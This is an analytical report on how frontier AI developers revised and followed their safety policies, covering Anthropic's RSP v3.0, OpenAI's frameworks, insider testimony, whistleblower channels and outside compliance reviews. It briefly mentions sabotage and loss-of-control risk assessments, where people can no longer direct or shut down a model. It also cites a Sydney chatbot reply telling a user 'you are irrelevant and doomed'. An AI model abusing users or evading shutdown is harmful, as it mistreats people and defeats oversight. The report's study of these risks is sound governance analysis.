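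### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The wording differs from that of version 2.2 on several central points.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, with the warning that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
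| Models that outgrow their security | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | A Risk Report discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Anthropic must protect against it once AI dramatically accelerates AI research | Anthropic recommends such protection to the industry |
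| Notice of changes | Publication "before any changes take effect" | Publication "prior to or on its effective date" |

Anthropic dropped its promise of stronger protection later but kept the safeguards it already had. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors did, and it added the Risk Reports and the safety roadmap.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect. It is debatable whether that met the old promise to publish "before" a change, but the new wording clearly allows it. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post, while the October 2024 entry runs to more than a page. Anthropic did explain the changes at length elsewhere, and some outsiders saw the new policy in advance and commented on it.

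### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes unusually frankly what the old policy was like from inside the company.

Karnofsky's argument starts with two thresholds that no Anthropic model had officially reached: being able to substantially help a state's weapons programme, and being able to dramatically accelerate AI research. People at the company understood both to require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that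 the effect would be similar.

Finding that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

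This admission affects how much we should trust a developer's report that its model is below a threshold, since any company will feel the same pressure if its policy attaches a heavy penalty to its own findings. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold, which was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

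Karnofsky also disputes that a pause would have worked as an alarm. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a randomised controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused would look alarmist and its rivals would carry on.

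His account contains some of the best evidence that the old policy governed Anthropic's conduct. He believes Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without something very like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to build filters into the product, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers deserved exemptions. They cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it.

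He recalls that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. His account lends support to AI Lab Watch's guess about why Anthropic exempted such insiders in May 2025. Anthropic's changelog gave a different reason, that the dangers did not warrant protection against these insiders. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders learned about the difficulty of meeting the requirement nine months after the exemption.

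Karnofsky was in a good position to know this, but he was also defending his own work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's share sale through his wife, the company's president. By source-grading standards, his admissions about the old policy deserve more weight than his optimism about the new one.

### The competitive argument and its critics

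Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, he told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Slashdot reports that Dario Amodei and the board approved the policy change unanimously.

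The old policy already allowed for that situation, though. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, instead of starting with strong safeguards and lowering them if rivals have none.

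Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception. He decided against it because he expected that using the exception would alarm nobody, and that other developers would conclude they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. The new policy keeps part of the old barrier to proceeding, because Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company justifies a decision to proceed largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create.

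Critics objected more to the broken expectation than to the reasoning. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, although in the post he held Anthropic responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. A third objection was that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that the change took him a year of hard work. That difficulty is real, but the company was evidently willing to spend the staff time and lose some of its reputation to make the change.

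Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

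Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept anything else. A forecast made 19 months in advance deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards, but it doesn't settle the motive, because a company also tends to discover a rule's flaws when it first has to apply it.

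### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. The *Preparedness Framework* it issued on 15 April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's broader exception was six months older, so any criticism of OpenAI for this clause should extend to Anthropic. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announced an adjustment, at least if they can tell that a safeguard has become weaker.

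In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or actions on a large scale. The 2023 version had listed it beside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and barred releasing any model that still scored "high" in any of these categories after safeguards. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

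The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI released its o3 model the next day and had rated several recent models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release. But those ratings don't show that a high one was imminent. One can also reasonably argue that testing a model before release reveals little about influence campaigns, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how widely.

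Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI has at least been consistent, as it again prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It sets no risk levels for the category. China similarly left its no-first-use promise out of its 2013 white paper and later restored it. In both cases, a reader who looked only at the deletion would have missed the later restoration.

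### One policy for the company and another for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two safety policies. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and neither company used its existing policy to comply. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She calls the result a "dual-track system", in which only the vague promises are legally binding.

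OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

Honest companies could have good reasons to keep two documents. Laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and a company may want its own policy to use a different definition. OpenAI's legal document, for example, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to keep its scaling policy focused on the measures it considers most important and address other legal requirements separately. Legal risk also discourages ambitious promises, so a single binding document might contain fewer of them than two documents do.

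When a company keeps two policies, an outsider can conclude less from a finding of compliance. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its legal framework, because the company designed that framework to be easy to pass. An outsider therefore has to say which document a company followed and check which promises appear in only one of them.

The rules on notice also differ. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days after a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework. For up to a month, an outsider could be checking the company against a policy it had already replaced.

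### The missing risk tiers

The first public dispute over one of these legal documents began in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes risk tiers from one to three. According to the report, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project stressed that there was no assessment for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

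OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had assessed the models under that framework, but the Midas Project objects that it has no assessment for loss of control.

The allegation is partly stronger and partly weaker than the headline suggests. OpenAI defines tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation, so it had no manipulation tier to assign. It promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It never expressly promises to publish the tier a model has reached. Readers can also work out the tier for biological weapons from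 the Preparedness Framework, because the definition of Tier 2 closely matches the "High" threshold.

OpenAI's reporting on loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". If no such details appeared for three releases in a row, the company did not do what it had described, whether or not it had to report a tier. The missing details are therefore a better basis for the complaint than the missing tiers.

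An investigator could settle much of this by asking for the Safety and Security Model Report that OpenAI says it prepares for each model covered by the framework. A loss-of-control assessment in the report, dated before the launch, would suggest that OpenAI did the work but failed to publish it. The lack of one would make it more likely that OpenAI wrote the category for regulators and never used it. Once someone pointed out the gap, a disorganised company would probably start publishing the assessments, while one that never meant to use the category might delete it from the framework.

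### Learning or retreat

The two main explanations for a revision are that the company learned its rules were badly designed, or that it retreated from rules that were about to become burdensome. Anthropic's rewrite is the best test of these explanations. If Karnofsky is right that the penalty was distorting Anthropic's judgement, the company should have found it easier to admit crossing a threshold once the penalty was gone. It did so in November 2026, when it stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated AI research.

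The same statement also supports the retreat reading. As Williams and Freund point out, that threshold uses the test Anthropic had previously applied to its highest level of AI research ability: two years of normal progress in one. At that level, Anthropic had required at least enough security to stop state-level thieves, and its old definition counted projected as well as observed progress. The match isn't exact, because the old test measured effective computing power rather than capabilities. But if Anthropic had kept version 2.2, it would probably have had to choose in November between pausing and using its exception, a choice it had removed less than nine months earlier.

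Dated drafts would help a little in telling whether Anthropic was learning from experience or retreating from a commitment. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic reported trouble ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6. If the drafts confirm this, the rewrite was not a panicked response to one model's results. They couldn't rule out a retreat planned well ahead, since the company's leaders already expected to reach the higher thresholds soon. The two explanations also overlap, because a company can learn from experience that it isn't willing to keep a demanding promise.

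How Anthropic uses its new freedom is better evidence. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused general releases in November. Anthropic gave up sales without a clear obligation to do so, which fits the learning reading better than the retreat reading. But the pause covers releases, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI *development* "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei now wants to slow it down.

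If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should also be working for rules that bind its competitors. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei's essay has since proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. A month before the essay appeared, however, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no new law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

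Later revisions have not all gone in the same direction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which could expose the company to criticism it would rather avoid. By then it had completed two of the roadmap goals it set in February. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which suggests that some of the first goals were easy. Harder goals will be more informative, especially if Anthropic has to choose between missing one and rewriting it.

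EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a framework on how fast AI development should proceed. If Anthropic commits in it to slow down at a stated point whatever its competitors do, the case for reading its February change as a retreat will be much weaker. If every commitment depends on what competitors do, Anthropic will have kept the freedom it gained in February.

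## What have insiders revealed, and how should their accounts be weighed?

Holden Karnofsky still worked at Anthropic when he described the pressure to conclude that its models were below a threshold. Most other insiders who have described how a company treats its safety promises had left or spoke anonymously. The most detailed accounts are about OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because outsiders have had more OpenAI insiders to hear from. About half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company later brought former employees and directors into court.

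### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft later wrote that the two companies had "exercised this review process" on several models, including GPT-4. Insiders say that Microsoft first let people in India use GPT-4 without the board's approval. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft didn't say that the review came before every test.

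The earliest public trace of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in India is a user's complaint on the company's support forum, dated 23 November 2022 and found by Fortune (2023). The user, who was in India, reported that the chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't authenticate the replies, but they resembled those other users received three months later. The post is good evidence that the chatbot was live in India that November, but it doesn't indicate which model the chatbot ran on.

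Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later confirmed they had, that OpenAI had advised against the tests, and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, testified about the episode in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to CryptoRank, she said that chief executive Sam Altman had not told the board about the deployment, and that she heard of it informally after a board meeting at which he didn't mention it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the test one of the red flags that led to the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

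The accounts leave it unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leaders did not learn of it at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from staff below the leadership. If Altman didn't know either, he wasn't concealing anything by staying silent at the meeting. Microsoft skipped the review, so the episode is better evidence about whether Microsoft respected the joint board than about whether OpenAI did.

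Rosemary Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself posed no major risk. She objected because she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". Her complaint was about compliance, so it would stand even if nobody in India was harmed.

### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. Three people said safety staff had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

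A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had a week for testing but thought that was enough. He acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had decided not to work that way again. The team had done dry runs beforehand, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

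He also said that in April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had agreed on a fallback: if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan is more informative than the party, because a company determined to launch the new version whatever the results would not have needed a fallback. A dated record of the agreement would therefore be real evidence that the tests could have changed the decision.

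OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about 12 weeks after the launch. It describes testing by more than 100 outsiders between early March and late June. This doesn't contradict the insiders' accounts, because the outside testing was separate from the evaluations under the framework and some of it took place after the launch.

None of this establishes a breach of the framework, which barred the release of a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. Their evidence concerns how seriously OpenAI took the tests. It is consistent with both a company that does the required work with as little effort as it can (Explanation B) and one that ran out of time while applying a new procedure for the first time (Explanation D). The admission that the team needed a better method slightly favours D.

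### The computing power that never came

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a public pledge, made before its safety policy existed.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter and let researchers request extra capacity in between, but the sources said the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president,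 Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, but they did not address the 20%.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had affected the team from the start. They all described a shortage but disagreed about its cause, which makes it slightly less likely that they had agreed on a story.

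The wording of the pledge is a bigger difficulty. One source said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Spread evenly over four years, it would have meant 5% of the July 2023 total each year, but OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI had missed no deadline when it dissolved the team after ten months. It could even have used the promised computing power for similar research elsewhere in the company. The quarterly budgets and the log of refused requests would show whether it did. An investigator would need both, because the team's members knew how much computing power they had received but not necessarily the total it came from.

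### Resignations and statements in 2026

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February 2026. KFGO summarised warnings from three OpenAI employees at the time. One had resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to manipulation of users. OpenAI had fired another, a senior safety executive, after she opposed the release of AI erotica. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The third, an engineer, wrote of finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing".

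In September a researcher left Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026).

All of these people spoke first-hand about their own reasons, and there is no need to doubt their sincerity. But frontier safety policies don't cover advertising, erotica or unemployment, and a belief that AI could kill everyone is compatible with any of the four explanations. Someone who holds that belief might well leave a company that fully follows its policy, because they think the policy doesn't make the risk low enough. If such a resignation is about as likely at a company that follows its policy as at one that ignores it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the resignation should hardly change our view of whether the company follows its policy.

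Suppose instead that an engineer leaves Harrow AI and says that its new model scored 97 on the pathogen exam on 1 March and went on sale without filters on 3 March. She has named the rule, the result and both dates, so Harrow can produce the exam record if she is wrong. A statement like this, even from a junior employee, would be more useful to an investigator than a dozen eloquent resignation letters.

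### Grading two of the accounts

The military scale, which rates the source with a letter and the information with a number, works best when applied to one claim at a time, because the same person may be a good witness to some facts but not others.

| Claim | Source | Information | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India | C | 1 | Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it |
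| The joint safety board had not approved the test | C | 2 | Insiders agree and the claim fits the confirmed test; no board record is public |
| OpenAI ran GPT-4o's evaluations in about a week | F | 1 | A member of the team that ran them confirmed it |
| OpenAI "failed at the process" | F | 3 | OpenAI disputes it, and it is partly a matter of opinion |

McCauley is the source for the Indian case. She testified under oath, and she knows first-hand what Altman did or didn't tell the board. But she had voted to dismiss him, so she has an interest in showing that the board had good grounds, and her account of the test itself is second-hand. A rating of C, for a fairly reliable source, seems about right.

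The three people who spoke to The Washington Post get an F because readers don't know who they are. The reporters, who do know, might give them a B. The information still gets a 1 on the main point. The preparedness team member had taken part in the work and had good reason to defend it, so his confirmation is worth more than another complaint. Fortune's sources later put the testing period at nine days. They may include some of the same people, so they shouldn't count as further confirmation, and the two-day difference matters little.

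### Motive, selection, access and memory

Former employees may bear a grudge or work for a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. But some people speak against their own interests. Todor Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and he told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if Musk won. His willingness to act against his financial interest is evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere witness can still be mistaken.

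Employees who stay have motives too. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, according to The Next Web. In May, Achiam was among several witnesses who disputed in court that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). He is better placed to describe current practice than someone who left in 2024, but he also depends on the company for his job.

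People who leave also hold different beliefs from those who stay. Suppose Harrow has 100 safety staff, of whom 20 think it ignores its policy. Half of those 20 resign, and so do 4 of the other 80. A journalist who interviews all 14 leavers will find that 71% think Harrow ignores its policy, while a survey of the 86 who remain would give 12%, and the figure before anyone resigned was 20%. This kind of selection distorts opinions much more than specific facts. If one of the ten saw the company skip an exam, that happened regardless of how unusual her views are.

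Murati had inside knowledge of OpenAI as a senior leader, but she also took part in some of the decisions that other insiders criticise. She was involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests, according to Kahn's sources, and she agreed to the GPT-4o fallback plan. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes recorded testimony in which she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". If true, this is a reason to give Altman's own assurances a lower grade, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke any particular promise.

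Memory is less of a problem with insiders at AI companies than with the Soviet officers who described their war plans decades later, but witnesses in the Musk trial were still recalling events from more than three years before. In court, the other side can at least test what they say. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict shouldn't be read as a finding on whether the joint board had approved the test in India.

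Many reports also repeat the same few accounts. *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups published in 2025, draws on legal documents, media coverage and insiders' statements, according to Fortune (2025). Such a collection helps readers find the original witnesses, but it adds a new witness only if it includes someone who had not spoken before.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kahn reports that people who refused to sign would lose their vested shares, and that OpenAI could take back the shares of anyone who broke the agreement or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was correcting its paperwork.

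The agreements worked without OpenAI ever enforcing them, because a former employee with most of her savings in the company's shares would not want to risk breaking her agreement. Because of this, the silence of former staff before May 2024 is very weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

Staff are still bound by ordinary confidentiality terms, and can find it hard to tell what these terms cover. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. A letter from the three says that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI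 replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

Outsiders can't settle this without the rule, the messages, and some idea of how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar material. OpenAI may have had a good reason. But the researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If they are right, silence from OpenAI's staff has been weaker evidence of compliance since October.

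### The channels now open

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The letter is not binding, but it is a useful standard for judging the reporting channels opened since.

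| Channel | Position in December 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Company reporting policies | OpenAI published its policy in October 2024; Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously | The company investigates itself, and outsiders may never hear the result |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026; bars retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel | Covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents; no protection for going to the press |
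| The EU AI Office's reporting tool | Open since November 2025; EU whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Covers breaches of the Act, not of voluntary promises; hard to enforce for someone employed in California |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025; still a bill | Protects nobody unless Congress passes it |

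SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow a published safety framework, protects employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act on them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to METR would need protection from another source.

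Anthropic's use of two policies creates another gap. An employee could report a breach of its Frontier Compliance Framework as a violation of SB 53, but if the company broke only its Responsible Scaling Policy, she might have to show that the breach created a catastrophic danger. A late report or a skipped review would seldom meet that test, although these are the breaches an insider can document most easily.

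Unlike California's law, the federal bill would cover contractors, who do some of the testing. It would also prevent companies from using employment agreements to waive its protections. The EU's rules come closest to meeting the letter's last demand, since they protect some people who go public after the authorities have failed to act.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports under SB 53. Outsiders will then be able to see whether anyone is using the channel, though a low number could mean either that staff have little to report or that they are afraid to report.

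## What have outside reviewers found when companies let them in?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside reviewers see much more than before, but those reviewers have so far published more about how dangerous the models are than about whether the companies followed their safety policies. An invited reviewer can ask for the log of a safety test and compare its date with the launch date, whereas an employee who reports a skipped test risks her job and may have seen only part of what happened.

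### How a compliance review works

In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a GovAI paper, notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper covers six questions about how to design a review and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each.

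For the fictional Harrow AI, with its pathogen exam and its limit of 95, the three approaches might look like this:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An accounting firm that Harrow's managers choose | The same firm, with specialists in AI testing | A joint team that only Harrow's board can appoint or dismiss |
| With what information? | Documents that Harrow selects | Documents that the reviewer requests, and interviews | Direct access to exam logs, internal messages and staff |
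| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | Yes or no on the main rule | A rating for each clause | A rating for each clause, with checks on individual decisions |
| What does the public learn? | Who did the review, and when | A summary of the findings | The full findings, with a reason for every redaction |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | Managers receive them | The board must reply to them | A serious breach holds up the next release until Harrow fixes it |
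| When? | Once | Every year | Every year and before each major release |

Much of the reviewer's work is comparing dates. The reviewer lists the models Harrow released, finds each exam record, and checks that the exam took place before the release. For any score above 95, the reviewer also needs the date the filters started working, preferably from the filters' own activity log, because Harrow would find it harder to alter three separate systems than one memo. From each check, the reviewer can conclude that Harrow complied, that it didn't, or that the records don't settle the matter.

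Who chooses the information probably matters most. If Harrow selects the documents, the reviewer may miss whatever it leaves out, just as inspectors accounted for all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel but missed its undeclared nuclear work. Timing matters too, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

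Anthropic has promised a review about once a year, which is an ambitious schedule, but the review covers only procedural compliance with the company's main commitments.

### Internal audit and AVERI's assurance levels

A company can also set up a team to check itself. Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher, argued for this in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). His proposed team would continuously assess the company's risk management, stay independent of senior managers, and report directly to the board. Staff could also bring it their concerns. Such a team might have helped OpenAI's board if, as Tasha McCauley testified, the board heard only informally about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

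Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds cost and friction, that there is little evidence of its benefits, and that it depends on auditors who are able and willing to find fault. It also does little for outsiders directly, because the findings go to the board. But an outside reviewer could use the audit team's dated records, which would be made by people who had no part in the launch.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. According to The Decoder, it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. AVERI has completed no audits because, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains, it works on standards and leaves auditing to others.

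*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), led by AVERI, proposes audits that are broader than a compliance review. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and conduct with outside standards. They would examine internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the products on sale.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, each with more access and more confidence in the findings than the last. It recommends the first as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune (2026) likened the first level to the outside testing that companies already commission, while the fourth should be strong enough to support international agreements. The scale is useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week reviewing selected documents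 to a year working inside the company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in at least four cases it agreed that the risk in question was low. It was often much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument.

The first review in the series was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR agreed with the main conclusion but recorded one significant disagreement. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again shared an unredacted version. METR received a revised version during the review and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

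In May, METR (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before automating it fully.

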